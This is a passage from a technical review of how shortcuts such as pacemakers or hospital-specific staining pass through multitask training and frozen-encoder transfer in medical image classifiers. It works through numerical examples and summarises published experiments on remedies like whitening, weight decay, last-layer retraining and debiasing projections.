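Among 1,000 such patients, c and s are both correct for 760, only s is correct for 190, only c is correct for 40, and neither is correct for 10. The head is correct for 950, the same number as it would be with s alone. The clinical sign affects only the head's confidence, which is 99% when c and s agree and 83% when they disagree.

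In a population where s is unrelated to heart failure, the predictions still follow s, and accuracy falls to 50%. A head that used only c would classify 80% of patients correctly in both populations.

The AUROC falls less, from 0.80 for c alone to 0.65. It stays above chance because c still ranks the patients within each value of s. The AUROC for predicting s itself is 1.0. A model can therefore have an AUROC well above 0.5 for the disease, as the Michigan multitask networks mostly did, while its yes-or-no decisions depend entirely on the shortcut.

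Joint training adds the source task, which uses a separate sample where c agrees with pneumonia in 80% of patients and s is unrelated to both c and pneumonia. The source head's weight on c is again 1.39, but its weight on s is ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. The table gives the lowest average loss each task can reach, depending on what the encoder supplies. Predicting a probability of 0.5 for every patient gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

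| Encoder supplies | Source loss | Target loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| c only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| s only | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

The sum of the two losses is lowest when the encoder supplies both c and s. Adding s to an encoder that already has c leaves the source loss at 0.50 and cuts the target loss from 0.50 to 0.16, so the sum that joint training minimizes falls by the full 0.34.

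Multitask training favors the clinical feature c over the shortcut s only if c's reductions in the two losses add up to more than s's reduction in one. Here, starting with neither feature, c lowers each loss by 0.19, a total of 0.39, whereas s lowers the target loss alone by 0.49. For c to lower the total loss more, the shortcut would have to agree with heart failure in fewer than about 91% of patients.

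When the correlation is perfect, as in the Michigan training sets, the weight on s can grow without limit, and a network can bring the target loss arbitrarily close to zero using s alone.

### When the two diagnoses are correlated

A pacemaker is not a sign of either disease, but joint training can also lead a network to use the signs of one disease as a shortcut for the other. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, studied two tasks whose labels, Y_a and Y_b, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The labels agree with probability m, which can change from one population to another. Each task has its own normally distributed features. F_a has mean Y_a μ_a and variance σ_a², and F_b has mean Y_b μ_b and variance σ_b², so each task's features depend only on its own label.

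Let A = μ_a·F_a/σ_a² and B = μ_b·F_b/σ_b², which measure how strongly each set of features points to its own label. The likelihood of F_a is then proportional to e^(Y_a·A), and that of F_b to e^(Y_b·B). Someone predicting Y_a doesn't know Y_b, so the calculation has to add up both possibilities:

P(Y_a | F_a, F_b) ∝ e^(Y_a·A) × [m·e^(Y_a·B) + (1 − m)·e^(−Y_a·B)]

Dividing the value for Y_a = +1 by the value for Y_a = −1 and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

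2A + ln[(m·e^B + (1 − m)·e^(−B)) / (m·e^(−B) + (1 − m)·e^B)]

If m is 0.5, the second term is zero, and the best classifier for task a uses only task a's features. For any other m, it also uses task b's features. If the labels always agree, the second term is 2B, and both sets of features count in full. Otherwise the second term stays between −ln(m/(1 − m)) and +ln(m/(1 − m)), because F_b can't reveal more about Y_a than Y_b itself would. With labels that agree in 70% of cases, the limit is 0.85. (The appendix to the paper prints the ratio upside down, which would reverse every prediction but doesn't affect the conclusion.)

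Hu and colleagues add that even when m is 0.5, a classifier trained on limited data will give task b's features some weight by chance. Likewise, the pneumonia head's weight on the pacemaker would rarely be exactly zero in a real hospital's data. But a chance weight can have either sign, so it doesn't consistently counteract the shortcut.

The formula has no term for joint training. A single-task network also has access to both sets of features when an image contains them, and if the labels are correlated, the best single-task classifier uses both. Joint training makes the second set easier to use because the encoder already has to extract those features for the other task. It should therefore increase an existing reliance on them, which is consistent with the experiments.

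Hu and colleagues tested two synthetic datasets. Multi-SEM contains numbers generated much as in the derivation. Multi-MNIST contains images of two handwritten digits side by side, and the tasks are to name the left digit and to name the right digit. The training images contain certain pairs of digits, none of which appears in the validation images. To measure reliance on the wrong digit, they calculated how much each prediction changes in response to small changes in each part of the input. The spurious score is the share of that response due to parts irrelevant to the task.

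| | Multi-SEM, single-task | Multi-SEM, multitask | Multi-MNIST, single-task | Multi-MNIST, multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.846 |
| Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

Joint training raised the spurious score and lowered validation accuracy on both datasets. It didn't lower training accuracy, so the networks had no difficulty fitting both tasks. The single-task networks also had spurious scores well above zero, as expected if the correlation matters even without sharing. The accuracy gap on Multi-MNIST is only 0.028, and the published margins for each digit are about ±0.02, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

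The effect grew with the number of tasks. From two tasks to eight, multitask accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.719 and single-task accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.797. The multitask spurious score rose from 0.328 to 0.594. Hu and colleagues label these results Multi-SEM, but the figures for two tasks are the same as those for Multi-MNIST, so it isn't clear which data they used.

Their remedy, MT-CRL, replaces the single encoder with several smaller modules and learns how much each task should use each module. It penalises correlations between the modules' outputs and encourages each task to use few modules. It also penalises a module whose usefulness to a task differs between the training and validation data. Across five non-medical benchmarks, MT-CRL achieved an average relative improvement of 5.5% over plain multitask training, or 3.0% without the last penalty. Plain multitask training was on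 average 2.7% better than single-task training, so the harm on the synthetic data is not typical of joint training.

The last penalty works only if the correlation differs between the two datasets. If both have the same skew, as in the Michigan study, a pacemaker detector would be equally useful in each, and the penalty would not discourage the network from using it.

### Pneumonia and heart failure

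A source task can be unbiased with respect to pacemakers and still have labels correlated with heart failure. The Michigan patients all had acute respiratory failure, which usually has at least one of a few causes, so a patient without pneumonia is more likely to have heart failure. Even if the two diseases were independent in the general population, they would tend to be negatively correlated among these patients.

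A network trained on both tasks could learn to count signs of pneumonia as evidence against heart failure. That rule is sound for patients admitted with respiratory failure, but it would cause missed cases of heart failure in a clinic where most patients have neither disease and some have both. Freezing the encoder doesn't prevent this, because an encoder trained on pneumonia supplies the signs this shortcut uses.

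If both sets of labels come from the same patients, a strong link between the shortcut and one diagnosis limits how closely the two diagnoses can be correlated. Suppose heart failure is present in 95% of patients with a pacemaker and 5% of those without one, and half of each group has pneumonia. Heart failure and pneumonia can then be both present or both absent in at most 55% of each group. This limit doesn't apply when the two tasks use different sets of patients, as they did in the Michigan study.

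### Correcting for correlated labels

*Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (Makino, Geras and Cho, 2022) offers a correction that needs no retraining. It addresses a hidden cause that affects both labels but not the image. In the paper's example, the season determines whether people wear hats and scarves, but it can't be seen in an indoor photograph. A classifier trained on winter photographs learns that a scarf makes a hat more likely, and this stops being true in summer.

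An ordinary multitask model predicts the label y from p(y | x), where x is the image. That probability depends on how often y occurs together with the other label, y′. The probability of the image given both labels, p(x | y, y′), doesn't depend on this. By Bayes' rule, the pair of labels that makes the image most probable is also the pair with the highest value of p(y, y′ | x) / p(y, y′). In practice, Makino and colleagues choose the pair that maximises

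log p(y | x) + log p(y′ | x) − α log p(y, y′)

The network outputs p(y | x) and p(y′ | x), and counting pairs of labels in the training data gives p(y, y′). Setting α = 0 gives ordinary multitask prediction. Setting α = 1 completely removes the influence of the training frequencies, which amounts to assuming that all pairs are equally common among future patients.

For example, suppose 10% of training patients have both heart failure and pneumonia, 40% have only heart failure, 40% have only pneumonia and 10% have neither. For a new X-ray, the network gives heart failure a probability of 0.4 and pneumonia 0.8. Ordinarily, the prediction would be pneumonia alone. With α = 1, the score for both diseases is 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 3.2, and the score for pneumonia alone is 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1.2, so the prediction changes to both diseases.

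Makino and colleagues tested the correction on photographs of people and of indoor scenes, reweighting the test images to simulate different label frequencies. The correction improved accuracy more as the frequencies moved further from those in training, and the best α also rose. The pattern held for four kinds of model, including one made of two separate networks, which supports the view that correlated labels cause problems even without a shared encoder. The reported gains depend on knowing the best α for each shift. When it is unknown, Makino and colleagues suggest using the largest α that keeps accuracy acceptable on ordinary validation data.

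The correction can't remove a pacemaker shortcut because it uses only the frequencies of the two diagnoses. If the four combinations of heart failure and pneumonia are equally common in training, the last term is the same for all of them, so the correction has no effect, even if every patient with heart failure has a pacemaker.

### Can bias spread from one task to the other?

Adding heart-failure labels could also spoil a good pneumonia model. In *FairBranch*, Roy, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) call this kind of harm bias transfer. They say it occurs when joint training leaves a larger gap in a model's error rates between two groups, such as men and women, than training on the task alone. They attribute it to conflicting gradients. In their setting, each task has a second loss that penalises unfairness. The gradients of two such losses conflict when they point in opposing directions, so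 that a step that makes one task fairer makes another less fair.

FairBranch starts with fully shared layers and gradually splits them into branches, starting nearest the heads, so that only tasks with similar parameters keep sharing layers. If two fairness gradients within a branch conflict, it subtracts from each the component that opposes the other.

Roy and colleagues tested FairBranch on US census records and celebrity photographs, with up to 31 tasks, and compared it with four joint-training methods that had no fairness loss. Those four methods widened the gap between groups by an average of 0.001 to 0.040 across tasks relative to single-task training, depending on the method and dataset. With FairBranch, the average change was between −0.003 and zero, although some of the photograph tasks still showed bias transfer.

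These results concern gaps between groups, which can arise without any shortcut, and the method needs a record of each person's group. The method also corrects conflicts between tasks, and there is none in the pacemaker example because the pneumonia loss has zero gradient on the pacemaker detector. For the same reason, an encoder with room for both tasks could learn the pacemaker without making the pneumonia predictions worse. Bias transfer is more likely where tasks compete for the same features.

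### What would defeat the argument

The argument for separate minima assumes that the encoder has enough capacity. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) gives a limit for tasks that share a bottleneck. The information the shared features carry about each label, summed over all tasks, can't exceed the capacity of the bottleneck plus the overlap between the labels. If tasks are added without extra capacity, some must eventually lose information unless their labels overlap. But two yes-or-no diagnoses contain at most two bits in total, far less than 1,024 features can carry.

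Wu and colleagues conclude that tasks share features only when the shared capacity is limited, and that they interfere with each other when it is too small. But limiting capacity doesn't guarantee that the encoder drops the shortcut. In the worked example, an encoder that could supply only c or s would do better with s, since the losses sum to 0.89 with s and 1.00 with c. A single feature that blended the two equally would give 0.81, lower than either, and would still contain the shortcut. Training would favor c over s only if the source loss had at least 1.6 times the weight of the target loss, or if a second unbiased task relied on the same sign.

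Strong regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, could also make the network drop a feature that serves only one task, but again the feature that survives may not be the shared one. If the example carried a fixed penalty for each feature, the best encoder would supply both features for penalties below 0.23, s alone for penalties from there to 0.49, and neither for higher penalties. No penalty would make c alone the best choice. Weight decay, the usual form of regularisation, penalises large weights instead of counting features, so the exact figures would differ. A penalty would still favour the shared sign only if that sign reduced the training loss more than the shortcut did.

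The most promising exception is a shortcut that is harder to learn than the clinical sign. Suppose the encoder can read the shortcut s correctly in only 75% of patients, and its errors are random. Its reading then matches heart failure status in about 73% of patients instead of 95%, and the weight on s falls from 2.94 to 0.97. The clinical sign c has a weight of 1.39, so the prediction now follows the clinical sign whenever the two disagree. This may be why the difficult filter did so little harm in the Michigan study, whichever way the network was trained.

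Joint training can help by teaching the encoder the clinical sign c early. At the start of training, when every prediction is 0.5, the average gradient on the target head's weight for s has a magnitude of 0.45. It falls to 0.29 once the head has learned to use c, because c already explains some of the cases that s would explain. That is still large enough for the network to learn the shortcut if training continues. If c agreed with the diagnosis in 99% of patients, the gradient would fall to 0.02, and training might well stop before the network learned much about s. A source task therefore protects most when it teaches signs that are nearly enough to make the target diagnosis on their own. In acute respiratory failure, a chest X-ray rarely provides such signs.

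## Why does freezing the features help, and how much of the shortcut still gets through?

Freezing the encoder helps because training on the heart-failure labels then only sets the head's weights on existing features, so it can't teach the encoder to detect pacemakers. But an encoder trained on an unbiased task usually still encodes attributes that the task doesn't need. With a large enough weight, even a faint trace of such an attribute can strongly influence the prediction, unless the trace is noisy or something in the training keeps the head's weights small.

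### What the head can and cannot do

When the encoder is frozen, training still increases the head's weight on a feature that tracks pacemakers, as it would in joint training, but the feature doesn't get better at tracking them. Among patients with the same diagnosis, if the features have the same distribution with and without a pacemaker, no choice of weights can make the score depend on the device.

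In the earlier worked example, a clinical sign c agrees with heart failure in 80% of patients and a shortcut s agrees in 95%. If the frozen encoder supplies only c, the head predicts heart failure correctly for 80% of patients, whether or not s is related to the disease.

Suppose the encoder outputs c and 0.2·s, the shortcut at a fifth of its size. The best head has an effective weight of 2.94 on s, which now takes a weight of 2.94/0.2 = 14.7 on the smaller feature. Its predictions are identical to those of a head given s at full size, and its accuracy drops to 50% where s is unrelated to the disease. Shrinking a feature gives no protection on its own because it removes no information.

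### What keeps the weights small

Weight decay can stop the head from reaching 14.7. It adds a penalty, τ times the sum of the squared head weights, to the average loss. Giving 0.2·s the same influence as s takes a weight five times as large, which makes the penalty 25 times as large. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the penalty for using a direction in feature space is inversely proportional to the variance of the features along it.

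The table gives the best weights for the example at three penalties. The weight shown for s is its effective weight, which includes the factor of 0.2 where the encoder shrinks s. When c and s disagree, the prediction follows the one with the larger weight.

| Penalty τ | Weights on c and s, encoder supplies c and s | Weights on c and s, encoder supplies c and 0.2·s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 and 2.94 | 1.39 and 2.94 |
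| 0.001 | 1.24 and 2.75 | 1.00 and 1.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 and 2.07 | 1.05 and 0.47 |

With the small copy of s, the clinical sign c outweighs s once the penalty τ exceeds about 0.003. With s at full size, s outweighs c at every penalty. The default logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, is equivalent to setting τ to 1 divided by twice the number of patients. For the 528 patients in the Michigan training set for age, that would be about 0.001, which is too weak to keep s from outweighing c. For 16,641 patients it would be 0.00003, so the default protects less as the dataset grows. These thresholds don't carry over to a real encoder, which has many features of different sizes. Tuning the penalty doesn't help if the validation patients share the skew, as they did in the Michigan study.

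Early stopping has a similar effect. At the start of training, the effective weight on c grows at a rate of 0.30 per unit of learning rate. The weight on s would grow at 0.45 if s were at full size, but it grows at only 0.018 for the small copy, because the factor of 0.2 applies twice, once in the gradient and once in the score. If training stops early, the model will have learned c and hardly any of s.

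If s agrees with every diagnosis, as the attributes did in the Michigan study, stopping early only delays the outcome. s then separates the two classes perfectly, and Holstege and colleagues note that gradient descent without a penalty converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the smallest possible weights. In the example, that classifier puts a weight of 5 on 0.2·s and zero on c, since any weight on c would push patients with a misleading sign toward the wrong diagnosis.

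Noise in the features protects more reliably, because no choice of weights can remove it. As in joint training, the head relies on c without any penalty if s is hard enough to read, which in the example means that s can be read correctly from the features in fewer than 83% of patients. The protection therefore depends on how accurately s can be read, not just on whether it can be read at all.

### Attributes stay readable when the task doesn't need them

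Training on one task weakens the features that the task ignores, but it seldom removes them. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two older image networks, on artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained each network to name one of the three properties, then froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its features to see how well those features predicted the other two.

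The irrelevant properties were harder to read than in an untrained network with random weights, but could still be read with better than chance accuracy. This "partial suppression" also appeared with images of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, where the networks learned to name either the large letter or the small one. Much of the information that survives is present before training starts. With the letter images, a classifier could name either letter from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. With the images that had three properties, a classifier could read colour perfectly from the same layer.

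An easy attribute is more likely than a difficult one to remain readable in a network's features. In a further experiment, small networks received strings of 32 ones and zeros containing two possible cues. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue, but the difficult one required a nonlinear combination of inputs. The easy cue remained fairly readable even when it did not predict the label, while the difficult cue was reliably readable only when the network was using it. By this reasoning, frozen transfer should protect least against the attributes that are easiest to detect in an image. The Michigan result for sex is consistent with this, since predictions from frozen transfer still tracked sex with an AUROC of 0.84.

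Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which features a trained one might use. A hospital could do the same before choosing a source task. If a linear classifier can already detect the attribute from the untrained network's features, an unbiased source task is unlikely to remove it. Their AlexNet results also favour taking features from late in the network, because the irrelevant properties became harder to decode with each layer.

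Much larger and newer encoders show the same pattern. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) reports that features from three pathology foundation models, UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow, can be used to identify the institution a tissue image came from, although diagnosis doesn't require this information. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) trained small classifiers on frozen features from eleven models to tell apart four hospitals that had contributed breast-cancer slides, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.99. ResNet-50 scored 0.83, and most of the specialised pathology models scored higher, so pretraining on medical images didn't make the hospital harder to identify. The differences between hospitals probably come from staining, tissue processing and scanners.

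### Fitting a head to confounded labels

These studies measure whether the features encode the shortcut, not whether a classifier uses it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) measured use in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* by training classifier heads on confounded labels over the frozen features of six pathology foundation models. They took four two-class cancer datasets, kept slides from two medical centres in each, and built training sets in which the correlation between centre and diagnosis grew from none to complete in five steps. They kept the number of training slides fixed, and the test slides never had the correlation.

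Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, generally fell as the correlation rose. Since the encoders were frozen, the head must have used centre information already in the features. Carretero and colleagues summarised each model by averaging its balanced accuracy over the whole range of correlations, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The table gives the results for the simpler of their two heads, rounded to whole numbers.

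| Frozen encoder | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88 | 79 | 89 | 84 | 85 |
| KEEP | 82 | 55 | 86 | 83 | 76 |
| Virchow2 | 89 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 72 |
| UNI2 | 88 | 64 | 67 | 69 | 72 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 82 | 56 | 65 | 67 | 68 |
| Kaiko | 83 | 62 | 62 | 63 | 67 |

CONCH and KEEP, which were trained on paired images and text, encoded the centre least by two measures and had the highest mean scores. Kaiko encoded it most, followed by H-Optimus-1, and these two had the lowest mean scores. This ordering would be expected if protection depends on how strongly the frozen features encode the attribute. But the comparison covers only six models, and the summary score combines robustness with general ability. KEEP scored 55 on the lymph-node slides, lower than Kaiko, even though its features encode the centre less strongly.

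The experiment resembles frozen transfer only in its second stage. The encoders came from broad pretraining rather than training on an unbiased diagnosis, and the heads were larger than a linear layer. Each head used an attention mechanism to pool features from many patches of a slide, then passed the result to a small neural network. The simpler of the two pooling methods scored slightly higher, by 1.2 points on average.

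### Is the shortcut in the encoder or in the head?

Research on last-layer retraining suggests that freezing may protect the wrong part of the network. As Holstege and colleagues describe it, Deep Feature Reweighting, a method by Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the encoder of a network trained on confounded data and fits a new head to a small dataset in which every combination of label and attribute is equally common. If the new head performs well on all groups, the encoder must already have held the useful features, and the old head gave them too little weight. Holstege and colleagues cite studies in which the method was remarkably effective, including work by Izmailov and colleagues, and others in which it was not enough.

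Their own results also support the idea. They used Waterbirds, a standard test in which networks must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background, water or land, matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs. They trained every layer of a ResNet-50 on these images, then froze the encoder and fitted a new head to the same images. Whitening the features before fitting the head raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. The encoder and labels were the same with and without whitening, so the encoder must already have contained information about the birds that the ordinary head underused.

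This is a concern for frozen transfer, which fits the head to the confounded data. But a shortcut needs both an encoder that supplies the attribute and a head that gives it weight, so blocking either one is enough. Last-layer retraining leaves the attribute in the features and uses balanced data to reduce the weight the head gives it. Frozen transfer relies instead on the encoder supplying little of the attribute, since the head is still free to use it.

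The worked example shows when retraining the head is enough. A network trained on heart failure alone, with s agreeing in 95% of patients, can still lower its loss from 0.20 to 0.16 by learning c. If it learns both, a new head fitted to balanced patients gives s a weight of zero and c a weight of 1.39, and accuracy is 80%, as good as with an encoder that never learned s. If s agrees with every diagnosis, c adds nothing, so the encoder may not learn it, and a new head can't recover a clinical sign that training has suppressed. Similarly, Hermann and Lampinen found that when two properties both predicted the label perfectly, their networks represented one much more strongly, and the other was sometimes harder to read than before training.

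Last-layer retraining therefore suits cases where the correlation is imperfect, the clinical sign is fairly easy to detect, and the hospital has a record of the attribute and some patients who break the pattern. Frozen transfer suits the opposite case, because it needs no record of the attribute in the target data and can work even when every patient fits the pattern. However, the source task must have taught the relevant signs, and the attribute must be hard to read from the resulting features. If the attribute is as easy to detect as sex, the head will probably learn to use it, and balancing the patients used to fit the head is more promising.

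### Whitening can help or harm

Whitening rescales and recombines the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Holstege and colleagues recommend it because an ordinary linear head relies more on directions with large variance, and in a network trained on confounded data those directions often carry the shortcut. Whitening removes this bias without any record of the attribute. It improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. On MultiNLI, a language task where negation words act as the shortcut, it made no statistically significant difference.

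Whitening could have the opposite effect in frozen transfer. If the source task has left only a small trace of the attribute in the encoder's features, the head's tendency to rely on large features helps keep the shortcut out. Whitening c and 0.2·s gives the same result as whitening c and s, so the penalty no longer suppresses the small copy, and s outweighs c at every value of τ. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a routine step before fitting a linear model, would also restore the small copy to full size. Holstege and colleagues didn't test such encoders, because all of theirs had been fine-tuned on the confounded task.

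Whitening also depends on the real sign being more reliable than the shortcut. In the simulation, the real feature predicts the label almost perfectly, while the attribute matches it in 90% of cases. The formula then gives the real feature a weight of 0.97 and the attribute an effective weight of 0.02, however large the attribute's feature was initially. In the heart-failure example the shortcut is more reliable than the real sign, so a head that weights features only by how well they predict the training labels will rely on the shortcut.

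### Removing the attribute from frozen features

A hospital that has recorded the attribute can try to remove its trace directly. Zhang placed a small trainable layer, called a projection, between a frozen pathology encoder and two classifiers, one for the type of breast cancer and one for the hospital. The hospital classifier learned to identify the hospital, but its gradient reached the projection with the sign reversed, so the projection learned to make the hospital harder to identify while keeping the features useful for diagnosis.

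For UNI, the AUROC for predicting the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, according to the three-decimal figures that Phuntsho and colleagues quote. The hospital AUROC fell less with other encoders. With Phikon-v2, it fell from 0.99 to 0.76, which is still far above chance.

The low scores may overstate how much information was removed. The projection was trained to defeat one particular classifier, and a new one might still identify the hospital. Zhang doesn't say whether a new classifier was trained on the projected features. Some of the published accuracies are weak evidence that hospital information remains. For Virchow, the hospital classifier was right 18% of the time, when random guessing among four hospitals would give about 25%. Unequal numbers of images per hospital could also explain a figure below chance.

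The data also made it easier to remove the hospital signal than it would be in practice. The 80 slides were selected to balance the diseases and hospitals, so the projection could remove the hospital without losing much about the disease. When each disease comes mainly from one hospital, the features that identify the disease and the hospital overlap. Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat, an established method that estimates and removes each centre's effect on a feature's average and spread, to their confounded training sets. The summary score fell in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, head and dataset, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. The score often improved on the lymph-node slides, by 7.8 points in one case, but fell in nearly every case on the breast slides, by up to 8.5. If centre and diagnosis coincide completely, no calculation on the training data alone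 can separate a centre's effect on a feature from the disease's.

A better measure of success is whether the predictions stop changing with the attribute. ScanGen, a method from Phuntsho and colleagues, trains a projection over frozen features to give similar results for the same tissue digitised on different scanners. For predictions of a gene mutation, variation between scanners relative to the average prediction fell from 0.389 to 0.121, and the AUROC rose from 0.738 to 0.768. Because the tissue was the same each time, the drop in variation shows that the predictions depended less on the scanner, which Zhang's hospital scores can't show.

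### What freezing costs

The worked example can also show how much accuracy a model loses when it lacks a clinical sign, such as an enlarged heart, which an encoder trained on pneumonia may not capture. Suppose this sign, h, agrees with heart failure in 85% of patients and is independent of c and s among patients with the same diagnosis. Its weight would be ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. The table compares accuracy where s is unrelated to the disease.

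| Encoder supplies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| c | 80% |
| c and s | 50% |
| c, h and s | 82.5% |

In the last row, c and h together have a weight of 3.12, just enough to outweigh the shortcut's 2.94 whenever they agree. In this example, the shortcut would outweigh even c and h together if it agreed with the diagnosis in more than about 96% of training patients. In the middle row, c alone never outweighs the shortcut. A frozen encoder that misses some of the clinical signs but lets some of the shortcut through can therefore reduce accuracy in two ways, because the head loses those signs and depends more on the shortcut.

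In some medical studies, frozen encoders do better than updated ones, and in others they do worse. Phuntsho and colleagues report the figures below, which come from work by Pai, Chakrapani, Nouyed, Qin and their colleagues.

| Encoder and task | Measure | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT model, classification | Balanced accuracy | 0.779 | 0.804 (all layers) |
| RETFound, cross-sectional retinal scans | AUROC | 0.987 | 0.997 (top 4 blocks), 0.994 (top 8) |
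| GLIP-T, finding lung nodules | Average precision | 0.319 | 0.400 (some layers) |
| MedSigLIP, retinal images | Accuracy | 94.4% | 94.8% (last 2 blocks) |
| RETFound, retinal images | AUROC | 0.933 | 0.869 (some layers) |
| The same RETFound models, external images | AUROC | 0.799 | 0.595 (some layers) |

Freezing hurt performance most in lung nodule detection, where the encoder had been trained on general images and the task required precise locations. For RETFound on retinal images, freezing was clearly better, and the gap widened on images from outside the training set. Enda and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern with brain-tumour slides. Frozen and fully updated versions of UNI did about equally well on local slides, but the frozen version did better on an external collection. The fully updated model's use of local shortcuts could explain this, but so could overfitting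 to a small dataset. None of these comparisons used a deliberately planted shortcut, so they measure the harm from freezing better than its benefit.

They also give no rule for how many layers to update. Results did not differ significantly between updating the top four blocks of RETFound and updating the top eight. Under the same test design, updating the last two blocks hardly changed MedSigLIP's accuracy but lowered RETFound's from 86.8% to 77.1%. Phuntsho and colleagues conclude that deeper updating is "not necessarily more shortcut-prone".

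Their main evidence is *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), in which Filiot and colleagues updated every layer of several pathology models. An index of how much the features group images by biology rather than by medical centre rose from about 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on other tasks mostly stayed level or improved. However, the training objective rewarded features that stayed stable when staining and scanning changed. The result shows that updating an encoder can remove an attribute when the objective rewards its removal. It doesn't contradict the Michigan finding that performance mostly fell as more dense blocks were tuned, because the only objective there was to fit confounded labels.

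For shortcuts, then, the number of updated layers matters less than which labels are used to update them. The same applies to low-rank adaptation, a popular compromise that leaves the pretrained weights in place and trains small additions to them. In a CT segmentation comparison by Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, cited by Phuntsho and colleagues, it gave similar results to full fine-tuning while training 68,100 parameters instead of 62.1 million. Unlike freezing, though, low-rank adaptation changes the encoder's features, because the additions sit inside the encoder. Training them on confounded labels could therefore strengthen a faint pacemaker feature.

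## What happens when the source task or the pretrained model is itself biased?

If the source task is biased, a frozen encoder keeps the bias, and the new head can use it. An encoder that learned to detect pacemakers because they predicted pneumonia still supplies that feature when a hospital trains a new head for heart failure. Full fine-tuning at least allows training on the target data to change the encoder. In the Michigan study, frozen transfer lost most of its advantage when the source task was strongly skewed, but the heart-failure data had the same shortcut, so the result doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Isolating it would require data where only the source task has the shortcut.

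### Why target data can leave an inherited bias untouched

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, ran experiments of this kind on photographs. By bias transfer they mean that a source model's biases persist after someone adapts it to a new task. (*FairBranch* uses the same term for harm that passes between two tasks during joint training.)

The analysis starts with a linear classifier that is trained on the source data and then on the target data. As with the heads in joint training, the gradient for the weights is the prediction error multiplied by the input, so each update on the target data is a multiple of some target input. Training on the target data therefore can't change the weights in any direction perpendicular to all the target inputs. Such directions always exist when there are fewer target inputs than numbers in each input. A colour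 image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, far more than the number of patients in most clinical datasets.

Suppose a model learned a weight of 3 from the source data for a pacemaker feature, which is 1 for patients with the device and 0 for everyone else. If no patient in the target data has a pacemaker, the gradient for that weight is always zero, so it stays at 3 unless weight decay slowly shrinks it. For a later patient who has a pacemaker, a weight of 3 multiplies the predicted odds of disease by about 20, raising a probability of 10% to 69%.

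Frozen transfer replaces the old head and its weights, but the attribute can still affect predictions in two ways. It can change features that the new head uses for other reasons. It can also activate a feature that was inactive on every target training image, so training never corrected the new head's random starting weight on that feature.

### A yellow square on photographs of dogs

Salman and colleagues planted a bias in ImageNet, where dogs make up 118 of the 1,000 classes, by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs. They trained one ResNet-18 on the altered dataset and another on the original, then adapted both to smaller datasets of flowers, food, aircraft, cars and other subjects. None of the target training images had the square. For testing, they added it to images that a network had classified correctly and counted how often the answer became wrong. Because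 a square can confuse any network, the evidence for a transferred bias is the difference in how often this happened between the two networks.

With a frozen encoder and a new head, the square caused more errors in the network pretrained on the altered source data, and this held for every target dataset. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not remove it. In repeat experiments with other architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of everyday objects, the bias again transferred through frozen features, but full fine-tuning left less of it than it had in ResNet-18.

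Adding the square to more of the dog photographs made the source model more sensitive to it. After transfer, however, sensitivity had no clear relation to how common the square had been, and even a small share of altered images was enough to make the final model sensitive. A weak bias in the source data may therefore matter as much as a strong one. In the Michigan experiment, by contrast, a slight skew in the pneumonia task did little harm. But Jabbour and colleagues measured how well the final model diagnosed, whereas Salman and colleagues measured how often the model's answer changed when they added the attribute.

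In the test most relevant to freezing, Salman and colleagues also added the square to the target training images, at random across all classes, so that it did not predict the class. Full fine-tuning then removed the bias, but some of it remained when the features were frozen.

Even on balanced data, a head may be unable to ignore an attribute, as the earlier worked example can show. Suppose the encoder supplies the clinical sign c and the shortcut s only as their sum, c + s. In the balanced target data, c agrees with heart failure in 80% of patients and s is unrelated to it. The best head then predicts a probability of 80% when both are positive, 50% when they disagree and 20% when both are negative. Its accuracy is 65%, and switching s from negative to positive always raises the prediction by 30 percentage points. Accuracy could reach 80% if full fine-tuning separated c from s, or if the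 encoder supplied them to a new head as separate features. How much bias a frozen encoder passes on therefore depends both on how strongly its features encode the attribute and on whether they keep it separate from the signs of disease.

### People beside dogs, and men's faces

Biases in real data rarely look like a yellow square, so Salman and colleagues also tested attributes that occur naturally in photographs. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on images in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then adapted it using 485 cat images and 485 dog images, all without people. The adapted network was still highly sensitive to people, whether they froze the encoder or fine-tuned every layer. As in the linear argument, the target data contained nothing that could correct the bias.

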